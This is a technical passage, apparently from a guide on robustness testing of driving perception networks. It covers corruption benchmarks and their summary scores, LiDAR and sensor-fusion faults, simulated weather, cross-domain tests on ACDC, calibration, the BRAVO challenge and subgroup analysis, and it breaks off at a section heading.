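Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues adapted the suite to object detection in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). They rewrote the corruptions to work on images of any size and applied them to Cityscapes and two collections of everyday photographs, one of them COCO. On Cityscapes, the corruptions reduced the AP of Faster R-CNN from 36.4 to 12.2, a third of its clean value, whereas on COCO it kept half. One likely reason for the difference is that street scenes contain many small objects.

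These figures describe detectors from 2019. The suite itself is still in use, and so are the summary scores that came with it.

### Summary scores that can disagree

Let P(c, s) be the network's score under corruption c at severity s. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average of P(c, s) over all corruptions and severities. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

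rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare errors with those of a baseline network. For one corruption, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ E_baseline(c, s)

where E is the error rate and both sums run over the severities. The mean over all corruptions is the mCE, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts each network's clean error, so it measures only the additional errors. By the ordinary mCE, the classifier ResNet-50 had improved a lot on the older AlexNet, at 77% of AlexNet's errors. By the relative version, it had not improved at all, so the gain came from better accuracy on clean images.

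A worst-case score is the lowest score across all tested conditions. The following example compares two detectors under one corruption at three severities. The corruption error uses 100 minus mAP as the error and network B as the baseline.

| Measure | Network A | Network B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 40 | 36 | A |
| mAP at severities 1, 2, 3 | 30, 20, 10 | 24, 22, 20 | A at severity 1, B at 3 |
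| mPC | 20 | 22 | B |
| rPC | 50% | 61% | B |
| Corruption error | 103% | 100% | B |
| Worst case | 10 | 20 | B |

B looks safer, but this depends on how often each severity occurs. If 70% of the degraded driving is at severity 1, 20% at severity 2 and 10% at severity 3, the weighted averages are 26 for A and 23.2 for B. A weighted average suits a claim about typical performance, but the worst case is more relevant for a hazard that a single miss can cause.

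The retained share (rPC) is the easiest of these measures to misread, because a network with a low clean score can retain a larger share of it and still perform worse on corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on street scenes repainted in the style of artworks, which made textures less useful to the network. It reached an AP of 28.5 on clean images and 14.7 on corrupted ones, an rPC of 51.5%. Training on both original and repainted images raised the AP to 36.3 on clean images and 17.2 on corrupted ones, but lowered the rPC to 47.4%.

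### LiDAR and multi-sensor faults

LiDAR has its own failure modes. Pulses from other vehicles' LiDARs produce false points (crosstalk), dark surfaces return too little light (incomplete echo), and wet roads reflect the laser away from the sensor. Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, tested segmentation networks on eight such corruptions at three severities. These are the mIoU results of two networks on the nuScenes driving dataset, with the mean over all eight corruptions calculated from the published scores:

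| Condition | HARP-NeXt | MinkowskiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.1 | 73.5 |
| Fog | 72.2 | 53.6 |
| Crosstalk | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Missing beams | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Motion blur | 34.9 | 73.4 |
| Mean over all eight corruptions | 59.9 | 56.4 |
| mCE (lower is better) | 105.7% | 100% |

HARP-NeXt has a higher average under corruption than MinkowskiNet but a worse mCE, which measures errors relative to MinkowskiNet as the baseline. Motion blur barely affects MinkowskiNet, so HARP-NeXt makes about 2.4 times as many errors there, and this one ratio dominates the mean. Without motion blur, HARP-NeXt would have an mCE of about 86% and rank ahead of MinkowskiNet.

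The nuScenes result reverses on SemanticKITTI, which was recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR. There, MinkowskiNet is better under crosstalk (58.3 against 43.8) and HARP-NeXt is better under motion blur (43.2 against 32.9). A developer therefore cannot assume that a network's published robustness is a property of its architecture, and needs to repeat the test with the vehicle's own sensors.

Vehicles with several sensors can compensate for some faults. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, camera failures alone did little harm to detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR, but camera failures together with lost LiDAR beams did much more. Is-Fusion performed best on clean data, with a nuScenes detection score (which combines mAP with errors in position, size and similar properties) of 74.0, but kept only 62% of that score on average. CMT started at 72.9 and overtook Is-Fusion by keeping 67%.

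Misalignment is harder to notice because the data from each sensor still looks normal. A rotation of 1° between camera and LiDAR shifts an object 40 m away by 0.7 m, which is more than the width of most pedestrians, and 3° shifts it by 2.1 m. Delays have a similar effect, since a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 11 m in 0.8 s. Possenti and colleagues point out that a fusion network cannot correct such an offset by giving one sensor less weight.

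Faults in different sensors can also have a common cause. Fog affects the camera and the LiDAR at once, so a fog test that degrades only one of them overstates the benefit of having both. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies snow, fog and motion blur to both sensors at the same severity level. This is realistic only if that level corresponds to the same weather for both sensors, which requires a physical model.

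### Simulated and generated weather

Fog has a simple physical model. A camera pixel showing an object at distance d receives

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where J is the colour without fog, A is the colour of the fog, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which expresses how quickly fog weakens light. Visibility is the distance at which contrast has dropped to 2%, which works out as 3.912/β.

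Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic fog to street scenes. At attenuation coefficients β of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, or visibilities of about 780, 390 and 195 m, the AP fell from 36.4 to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7. Some authors define visibility by a contrast of 5%, which changes the 195 m to 150 m for the same fog. A test report should therefore state β as well as visibility.

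LiDAR light crosses the fog twice, so its factor is exp(−2βd). In the densest of these fogs, 37% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches the camera undisturbed, but only 14% of the laser light completes the round trip. (The calculation assumes that fog weakens both kinds of light equally.)

Rain is more complicated because it changes the scene as well as the air. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) add rain to clear photographs. One pretrained network estimates the distance of every pixel, and another finds the road and pavement. The software then draws blurred reflections on the ground, adds puddles, applies fog according to distance, and draws rain streaks in ten layers from near to far. In a survey, 77 participants ranked the results as more realistic than those of three earlier methods.

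The study also found that, compared with streaks alone, reflections lowered the scores of segmentation networks most, and puddles lowered them slightly further. Tests that draw only streaks, like the one in the audit, can therefore underestimate the effect of rain. Streak tests can also overestimate it. An older streak renderer lowered the scores of the tested networks well below their level on real rainy images, so failing such a test may be due more to the renderer than to the network.

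The new method leaves out raindrops on the lens and covers only daylight. The severity of its effects depends partly on the distance network, since replacing that network made the fog thicker at high rain intensities.

Generative networks can learn the appearance of rain from real photographs. They may produce wet surfaces and lens drops that a rule-based renderer lacks, but they give the tester less control. TPSeNCE, the generative method in the comparison, has no setting for rain intensity and sometimes placed puddles outside the road. Tijink and colleagues discarded such images before the survey. In a robustness test, discarding images by eye would change the sample. A generator that moves or removes objects also makes the labels wrong, and a tester can check for such errors by having people relabel a random sample of the generated images.

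### The BSI and LatticeFlow traffic sign study

Before the audit, BSI and the Swiss company LatticeFlow had tried a stricter way of scoring robustness. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers on GTSRB. One was pretrained on everyday photographs, and the other was smaller and trained only on traffic signs.

An image counts as robust to a change, such as rotation within a given range, only if the network classifies every tested variant correctly. The robustness score is the share of robust images among those the network classifies correctly without any change.

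| Change | Self-trained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Brightness, same everywhere | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Brightness, different in each part of the image | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

This score is much stricter than average accuracy. Suppose a tester rotates 100 images to ten angles, and at each angle the network misreads five images, never the same image twice. The average accuracy is 95%, but only 50 images are robust. The score also falls as the tester tries more variants. Local brightness changes allow far more variants than a uniform change, which probably explains part of the drop from 93.9% to 37.4%. Two laboratories can compare their scores only if they used the same ranges and search.

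Berghoff and colleagues also tested changes in combination. In one example, 94.7% of images were robust to shifting and 93.0% to scaling, but only 85.5% were robust to both together, compared with about 88% if the two kinds of failure were independent. Degradations often occur together on real roads, such as rain at dusk with a dirty lens, so testing each one separately can overstate robustness.

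### How the test goes wrong

Severity levels often have no physical unit. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) degrades driving videos at five levels, with values from 0.08 to 0.75 that can't be converted to a rain rate or a visibility. Its sensor health index falls steadily as severity rises, but this doesn't confirm that the levels are realistic, because the index is calculated from the severity. DRIVE-C also has no object labels, so comparing a detector's output on clean and degraded frames measures its stability but not its correctness.

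Image statistics are a poor measure of how severe a corruption is. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial images, includes smoke and dust hazes that leave almost the same contrast, yet the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of people in one and 6% in the other. Michaelis and colleagues likewise found that the amount of change in pixel values did not predict the drop in performance. Fog changes every pixel but preserves local structure, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels but greatly reduces performance.

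Even physical units do not guarantee realism. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated their severity levels against degraded sensors, and they advise reading the results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. One remedy is to match simulated weather to real photographs, as the crowd-counting benchmark *CrowdCC* (2026) does for rain and snow.

A network can also score high because it was trained on the same kinds of changes that the test applies. Berghoff and colleagues trained both classifiers with random rotations of up to 15° and uniform brightness changes, and both did well on these. They scored much lower on local brightness changes, which suggests that such training may transfer poorly to other changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore advise against training on the suite's corruptions, and Michaelis and colleagues provide four additional ones, such as spatter, for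 use during development.

A carmaker has good reason to break this rule, because a network that must work in rain should be trained on rain. The test then needs a different rain simulator or recordings of real rain. Testers should ask for the full list of training augmentations and report results separately for corruptions that were used in training and those that were not.

Synthetic corruption can also make labels wrong. If fog completely hides 30 of 100 labelled pedestrians and the network finds 56, its recall is 56% for all pedestrians but 80% for the visible ones. The 80% is a fair measure of the network, while the 56% matters for the vehicle, which has to drive slowly enough to cope with what its camera cannot record. The tester should report both, and decide what counts as hidden before running the network, so that nobody can later exclude misses by classing them as hidden.

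Other corruptions change the correct label. A mirrored "keep right" sign becomes a "keep left" sign, so Berghoff and colleagues mirrored only signs whose class stays the same. *CrowdCC* adjusts the annotations when a corruption changes the correct count. When frames arrive late, the labels should still describe the present, because the vehicle needs to know where objects are now.

Finally, an average over the standard suite includes corruptions that a car will rarely encounter, such as frosted glass and elastic transformation. Suppose one detector scores 25 on the 13 other types and 5 on these two, while a second scores 24 on the 13 and 25 on the two. The second has the higher mPC, 24.1 against 22.3, although it is worse on the 13 types that matter for the vehicle. The suite also lacks low sun, drops on the lens, wet-road reflections and failed cameras.

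Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as in the real world, but their benchmark gives every corruption type equal weight. A carmaker can estimate the real frequencies from fleet recordings and weather records. Rare but dangerous conditions still need their own minimum scores, because they would barely affect a frequency-weighted average.

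## Testing on real weather, night, new places and new cameras

Tests on real recordings measure how a network performs in actual snow or darkness, which tests with synthetic corruptions cannot do. But they give the tester less control, because real snow images usually also come from different streets, a different camera and different annotators. Any of these differences could also explain a drop in the score.

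### Training on one domain and testing on another

A domain is a body of recordings with a common source and common conditions, such as clear daytime drives in one country. In a cross-domain test, the tester trains a network on a source domain, freezes it, and scores it on a target domain that played no part in the training. The result is often given as a drop:

drop = (source score − target score) / source score

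The comparison is fair only if a label such as "truck" means the same in both datasets, so the tester first matches the classes and discards those that only one dataset has. The tester also has to choose the image size, confidence threshold and training length using the source data, because choosing them on target images would be a form of leakage.

Scores on the same target data can also come from very different kinds of training. *ACDC* (2021) introduced a dataset of driving images in bad weather and at night. On this dataset, the segmentation network HRNet has an mIoU of 35.3 after training on Cityscapes alone and 75.0 after training on the new dataset's own labels. Unsupervised domain adaptation lies in between, since the network also trains on target images but without their labels. Only the 35.3 measures how HRNet copes with conditions its developers did not prepare for, because reaching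 75.0 requires them to collect and label suitable data first.

To find out which change causes a drop, the tester has to vary one thing and hold the others fixed:

| Change under test | Hold fixed | Difficult to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Weather or light | Route, camera, labelling rules | Different traffic, different season |
| Place | Vehicle, camera, weather | Signs, buildings and vehicle types all change together |
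| Camera | Place and moment, with both cameras on one vehicle | Slightly different viewpoints |
| Time | Route, camera, weather | Wear of the camera itself |

Testers cannot get perfectly matched recordings of clear and bad weather because, as Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiDSeg*, nobody can record the same moving traffic at the same instant in both.

ACDC (Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences) has 4,006 labelled images, divided evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with a photograph of the same scene in normal conditions. Annotators used the normal photograph to label things that weather or darkness obscures. They also marked the regions whose content is uncertain in the adverse-condition image.

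### Five detectors trained in clear daylight

In the November 2026 study mentioned earlier, Mahin and colleagues trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam footage. They tested the detectors on ACDC without adapting them, using four classes: cars, buses, trucks and people. The table gives mAP50 for each condition, and the last column gives the average over the four ACDC conditions as a share of the clear score.

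| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 73% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 75% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 80% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 69% |

Every detector does worst at night, when scores drop by between 50.4% (Faster R-CNN) and 62.9% (DETR). Faster R-CNN keeps the largest share of its score, but as with synthetic corruptions, this measure favours networks with low starting scores. YOLO11m scores higher than Faster R-CNN in every condition.

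DETR, the only transformer-based detector of the five, has the weakest result. But even in clear weather it scores at most half as high as Faster R-CNN, and it was trained with the same learning rate and number of epochs as the others. This suggests that those training settings did not suit it, so its result is poor evidence about transformers in general.

Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates degradation "caused solely by environmental domain shift", and they name illumination as the main limiting factor. The first of these claims goes too far. BDD100K and ACDC come from different continents and cameras, and the fog results show that this matters. Faster R-CNN scores 7% higher in fog than in clear weather. Fog does not make cars easier to see, so the foggy ACDC scenes must be easier in some other respect, or the difference is due to chance. (The study's drop formula sets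 any improvement to zero, which hides this.)

The results could well be due to chance, because some classes have very few examples. The fog images contain only 23 buses. Without buses, YOLO11m's score falls slightly in fog, from 0.70 to 0.69, instead of rising.

Poor visibility alone also does not explain the snow results. YOLO11m detects cars as well in snow as in clear weather, but its score for buses, which are larger, falls by 58%. Swiss buses may look different from the American ones in the training data, or the detector may mistake trams for buses.

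At night, YOLO11m loses 22% of its score on cars, 35% on people, 78% on buses and 91% on trucks. The reported 54% drop is in the mean score, which gives all four classes equal weight although the night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m finds five of the 22 trucks, and even if the trucks were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 8% to 45%. For cars and people alone, the drop is 27%, which is still large and is based on far more objects.

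It is also unclear what the rain test set contains. The study reports 1,661 rain images, but rain makes up only about a quarter of ACDC's 4,006 adverse images, or about 1,000.

### The missing control

A third test would run the same detectors on ACDC's normal-condition images to separate the effect of weather from that of the other changes. An extended version of the dataset has labels for 1,503 of these images, enough for a useful control. The difference in performance between clear BDD100K images and normal ACDC images would show the effect of the new country, camera and annotators, while the difference between normal and adverse ACDC images would mostly show the effect of weather or darkness.

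Suppose a detector scores 0.68 on clear BDD100K images, 0.60 on normal ACDC images and 0.32 on ACDC night images. The new country and camera then account for 0.08 of the total drop of 0.36, and darkness accounts for 0.28. If the score on normal ACDC images were 0.75 instead, the ACDC scenes would be easier than those of BDD100K, and darkness would lower the score by 0.43. Without the score on normal ACDC images, the reported drop could therefore overstate or understate the effect of darkness.

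The control is imperfect because the ACDC team mounted its camera differently for different conditions, and the traffic differs between paired images. A tester can limit these differences by comparing images from each condition, such as night, only with normal images from the same routes.

An experiment in *ACDC* already separates some of these effects for segmentation. It compares copies of the network DeepLabV3+, one trained on Cityscapes and the others each on a single ACDC condition, by their mIoU in all four conditions:

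| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The network trained on fog loses 28 points when tested on night images from the same dataset, so night is a large shift even without a change of country. The network trained on night images reaches only 59.2 on them, so roughly 9.5 of the 28 points are lost because night images are harder even after training on them. The other 18.5 are lost because the fog network wasn't trained on night images. More training data can help with the 18.5 points, but the 9.5 may need better headlights or another sensor.

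The same table indicates how well networks transfer between recording set-ups. Of the four networks that never trained on night images, the three trained on ACDC score between 38.0 and 46.0 at night, and the one trained on Cityscapes scores 25.0, although Cityscapes has about seven times as many training images as each ACDC condition. Familiarity with ACDC's camera and region probably explains much of this gap of 13 to 21 points, but training in any bad weather may also help at night. Running the Cityscapes network on ACDC's normal-condition images would again test this directly, and the extended dataset provides a benchmark for that comparison.

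The network that scores better in one set-up may score worse in another. When both are trained with ACDC's labels, HRNet beats the older DeepLabv2 on ACDC by 75.0 to 55.3. When both are trained only on Cityscapes, DeepLabv2 does better on ACDC, by 38.0 to 35.3. HRNet is large enough to fit both datasets, since it scores 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC when trained on them together. Its weakness therefore seems to lie in what it learns from Cityscapes alone.

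### Whether synthetic corruptions predict real results

Real recordings are expensive, so it would help if the synthetic tests of the previous section predicted how networks perform on them. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They scored Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on ACDC and on the 15 common corruptions at severity 3 of 5. They computed the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if one score rises exactly linearly with the other and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

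The last column of the table converts each correlation r into the probability that two randomly chosen networks rank in the same order in both tests, where 50% is chance level. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which holds if the scores are jointly normally distributed.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
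| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons, although not for every type of corruption. The average supports a rough ranking. The ranking will be less reliable than 77% for two candidates of similar quality, because easy comparisons between weak and strong networks raise a correlation calculated across many different networks.

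Predicting a network's night performance takes more than a ranking. If three networks score 60, 65 and 70 on corrupted images and 20, 22 and 24 at night, the correlation is perfect, but you still couldn't predict the 20 from the 60 without first measuring some networks at night. The actual correlation between brightness and night scores is only r = 0.270, so knowing a network's brightness score reduces the uncertainty about its night score (measured as a standard deviation) by less than 4%.

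Several factors may explain the weak results. The suite's brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it doesn't simulate darkness or the headlight glare, sensor noise and unlit areas that come with it. Its synthetic fog ignores how far away objects are, which the physical formula takes into account. Frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals on the image, predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate which real conditions it predicts. The scores on real images also reflect changes of camera and place, which no corruption in the suite imitates.

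Synthetic corruptions are useful for discarding weak networks early. A pass mark for night performance has to be based on real night recordings, or on a simulator checked against them.

### Confidence under shift

A vehicle can slow down or rely on other sensors if its network reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the network is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

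ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the share of correct predictions and the average confidence in the bin. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes. Sixty fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9, and 54 of them are right, so the gap is zero. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.6, and 16 of them are right, so the gap is 0.2. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

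In the study by Mahin and colleagues, calibration worsens under shift for two of the five detectors. Faster R-CNN's ECE rises from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rises from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. For the three YOLO detectors, ECE is at most 0.021 in clear weather and falls to about 0.014 at night.

YOLO's better ECE at night doesn't make it more trustworthy in the dark, because ECE covers only the boxes a detector outputs and ignores the objects it misses. YOLO11m misses 45% of people in clear weather and 64% at night. ECE also depends on how many low-confidence boxes the evaluation keeps. If the detector in the example output 900 more boxes with a confidence of 0.01, nine of them correct, its ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0.008 even though its other boxes stayed the same. A tester should therefore compute ECE above the confidence threshold used in the vehicle and report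 recall next to it. It also helps to state whether the detector is overconfident or underconfident, because ECE doesn't distinguish between the two.

*ACDC* uses masks of the regions its annotators marked as uncertain to test whether segmentation networks have low confidence in the right places. The score rises when a network has low confidence in those regions and falls when it has low confidence elsewhere. DeepLabV3+, trained on all of ACDC, scores 70.0 with confidence set to full everywhere and 67.8 with its own confidence values. It would score 73.3 if its confidence values identified the uncertain regions perfectly. The potential gain is largest at night. A copy of the network trained and tested only on night images scores 59.2 with full confidence and 59.1 with its own values, but would score 67.1 with perfect ones.

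### BRAVO and unknown objects

A network can also meet objects that belong to none of its classes, such as an animal or lost cargo. It has no correct label to give them, so the best it can do is to report low confidence. The BRAVO challenge, described by Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, scores this ability together with segmentation quality and calibration. It has six test subsets:

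- ACDC, with real fog, night, rain and snow
- SMIYC, with real scenes that contain unusual objects
- synrain, 500 scenes with synthetic raindrops on the lens
- synflare, 308 scenes with synthetic light flares
- synobjs, 656 scenes with inserted objects from 26 unknown classes
- outofcontext, 329 scenes in which random backgrounds replace the road and pavement

The last four are altered Cityscapes validation images, so their underlying scenes and camera are familiar to networks trained on Cityscapes.

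The semantic score S combines mIoU with ECE and four measures of how well confidence separates right from wrong pixels. The score for unknown objects, O, measures how well low confidence singles out their pixels. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two:

BRAVO = 2 × S × O / (S + O)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. One entry scored 66.3 on semantic segmentation but only 22.5 on unknown objects, so its index was 33.6, whereas an ordinary average would have been 44.4. Across all submissions, the two scores were practically uncorrelated (−0.05), so you can predict almost nothing about how a network handles unknown objects from its segmentation quality.

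*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes the entry that won the challenge's single-dataset track with an index of 77.9. Two of its variants show a conflict between detecting unknown pixels and giving reliable confidence on ordinary ones. Both use the same very large pretrained network, but one ends in a simple linear layer and the other in a more elaborate decoder, Mask2Former. With a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels, the linear version wrongly flags 15.3% of the ordinary pixels as unknown, and the Mask2Former version only 4.5%. But Mask2Former's confidence on ordinary pixels is less reliable, with an ECE of 5.0% against 1.8% for the linear version. A developer has to decide which weakness the rest of the vehicle can better tolerate.

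The subset results are another reason to be cautious about synthetic data. The competing entry "Model selection" beats the team's best networks on synthetic raindrops, flares and backgrounds, but on the real weather in ACDC it scores 66.6, while the team's best network scores 69.4.

The challenge also had a second track, in which teams could train on several datasets. Its best index was 62.6, well below the 77.9 achieved by training on Cityscapes alone. Vu and colleagues call this their most surprising finding. However, the two tracks had different entries, and the first track's winning network does not appear in the second track's results, so the gap doesn't prove that varied training data is useless.

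### Large pretrained backbones

The winning entry won mainly because of its backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features for a task-specific part to process. The backbone was DINOv2, pretrained on a vast image collection without labels. Kerssies and colleagues compared it with a network of the same size pretrained on ImageNet, using the same linear layer and Cityscapes training for both. The mIoU, averaged over all subsets except SMIYC, was 66.5 with DINOv2 and 44.9 with ImageNet pretraining. The largest versions of DINOv2 reached more than 77. However, the network pretrained on ImageNet had the lower ECE, 1.7% against 2.5%, so a low calibration error alone doesn't show that a network is capable.

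DINOv2's successor DINOv3 has helped to raise scores on ACDC further. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, combine it with a training method that mixes patches of the same class within an image, so that the network learns to ignore differences in appearance between, say, dry and wet road. The table compares their result with others on ACDC:

| What the network saw of ACDC in training | Network | mIoU |
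|---|---|---|
| Nothing | HRNet (2021) | 35.3 |
| Images without labels | FDA, the best such method in the 2021 comparison | 45.7 |
| Images without labels | MIC with an older backbone (2023) | 70.4 |
| Images without labels | ICM with DINOv3 (2026) | 75.7 |
| Labelled images | HRNet (2021) | 75.0 |
| Labelled images | LiDSeg, a compact network (2026) | 75.1 |

By late 2026, a network trained on ACDC's images without labels does as well as HRNet did with labels in 2021. Much of the recent progress comes from the backbone. Li and colleagues report that their mixing method adds 1.3 to 2.0 points to MIC with DINOv3, so that combination already scored about 74 without it. With labels, Leta and colleagues reach the same level using a network small enough to run in real time on a vehicle-class computer.

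The gap remains, however. Li and colleagues suspect that their method is less effective in severe darkness, where the network confuses sky with vegetation. Its IoU for sky is 77.4, while several older methods with a lower mIoU exceed 95. More importantly, the score of 75.7 comes from a network trained on images of the same four conditions from the same dataset. It shows that a developer can prepare for known conditions with few resources, but it doesn't show how DINOv3 would cope with unfamiliar ones. BRAVO gives better evidence of that, because its winning network was fine-tuned without ACDC images, but that network uses the older DINOv2.

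Large-scale pretraining also makes it harder to tell which test conditions are new to a network. A network "trained only on Cityscapes" may have a backbone that was pretrained on many web images of snow and night streets. That exposure is welcome in a vehicle, but it weakens the test as evidence about conditions that nobody anticipated. A tester should ask for a description of the pretraining data, search the data for the test images where possible, and include recordings made after the data was collected.

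## Finding weak subgroups and errors that matter for driving

Weather and time of day are easy to test separately because many datasets record them. A network may also perform poorly on people in dark clothing or behind parked cars, and if such people are rare in the test set, the total score barely reflects this. Testers look for these weaknesses by scoring subgroups of the test set, also called slices, whose members share a describable property. They also need to know which errors matter, since missing a pedestrian 10 m ahead in the lane is worse than missing one 80 m away on the pavement.

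### How the mix of conditions changes the total

The recall over all pedestrians is a weighted mean of the recall in each subgroup:

total recall = Σ share(g) × recall(g)

where share(g) is the proportion of the test pedestrians in subgroup g. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night. If 90% of the test pedestrians appear by day, the total recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925. With equal numbers by day and night, it is 0.825. The network is the same in both cases.

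The mix can also affect which of two networks looks better. A second detector with a recall of 0.93 by day and 0.80 at night scores 0.917 on the 90/10 mix, slightly below the first, but 0.865 on the equal mix. A developer who expects 30% of pedestrians to appear at night can recompute the totals, getting 0.875 for the first detector and 0.891 for the second. Reweighting corrects the proportions but not the content of each subgroup, so night scenes from lit city streets remain poor evidence about unlit country roads.

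The formula works for recall and accuracy, where each object counts once. For precision, each subgroup's weight is its share of the detector's boxes, so the weights depend on the network. Average precision isn't a weighted mean of subgroup values, because the evaluator ranks the boxes from all subgroups in one list.

### The search procedure

1. List attributes from the ODD, such as light, occlusion, distance and clothing.
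2. Give each test object a value for every attribute, by hand, with another network or by simulating the scene.
3. Score each subgroup and each combination of two attributes. Recall is usually the right score, because a false alarm has no clothing or age.
4. Set a minimum number of objects before looking at the scores, and report smaller subgroups as untested.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons.
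6. Test each suspected weakness again on fresh data.

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) used the language model GPT-5.5 Thinking to propose risky conditions for pedestrian detection. A manual review then reduced the list to conditions that simple signals could identify. Each condition has a weight that rises with how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is, and how likely people are to overtrust the system. Partly hidden pedestrians received the highest weight.

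The method then picks the riskiest frames for closer inspection. Of the 200 frames it picked from a pool of 1,000, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames. This difference is less impressive than it looks because only 366 of the 1,000 frames belonged to any risky condition, so random selection could reach only about 37% on average. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random frames, so almost any frame with pedestrians would have revealed a failure. The reporting rule, which requires a statement of how well the data cover each condition, is more useful. The pool contained two night frames and three with glare, far too few to draw conclusions about either condition.

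By the sampling formula given earlier, measuring a recall of about 80% to within 5 points requires roughly 250 independent pedestrians in each subgroup. Combining attributes quickly reduces the number of pedestrians per subgroup. Nine attributes with two values each give 18 single subgroups and 144 pairs, or 162 in total. Combining all nine gives 512 subgroups, so 10,000 pedestrians would average about 20 per subgroup.

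Testing 162 subgroups also produces false alarms. If a network is equally good on all of them and the tester flags every result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about eight subgroups will look weak. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the 162 comparisons, which gives about 0.03%. If overall recall is 90% and a subgroup has 400 pedestrians, the tester would then flag the subgroup when its recall is below about 85%, instead of 87%.

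The correction makes real weaknesses easier to miss, which is a serious drawback in a safety test. A good compromise is to search with the looser limit, then confirm the findings on new recordings with the stricter one. If the search finds five suspect subgroups, the tester has to correct for only five comparisons in the confirmation. The new recordings also give a fairer estimate of the size of each weakness, because the worst of 162 scores is usually worse than that subgroup's true score.

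### Labelled and simulated attributes

Human labels are the most dependable source of attributes, but they cover only what someone thought to record. In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) combined labels with properties computed from the images. They examined 21 factors on six networks, using real and synthetic street scenes with pedestrians up to 50 m away. Nine factors limited performance, including distance, crowding and fog. Occlusion had the largest effect.

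Bayzidi and colleagues call a factor "limiting" only if performance falls with it regardless of how often it occurs in the training data. This affects the remedy, since more training examples should help when a weakness comes from rarity but may not when it comes from occlusion. They draw the distinction partly by inspecting curves by eye, so it suggests a cause but doesn't prove it.

A simulator provides exact values for every attribute and lets testers change one at a time. In the Lamarr Institute article *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, researchers moved a pedestrian around a scene in the CARLA simulator and measured the IoU at each position. The network did better on closer pedestrians, but its results differed between left and right, so distance was not the only influence. The article warns that a weakness found along one attribute may come from a combination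 of attributes, such as position, contrast and occlusion.

Results from synthetic images transfer only partly to real ones. Bayzidi and colleagues found that the correlation between occlusion and recall was similar on synthetic and real images, but recall's correlations with edge strength and with brightness inside the pedestrian's bounding box differed.

### Automatic discovery

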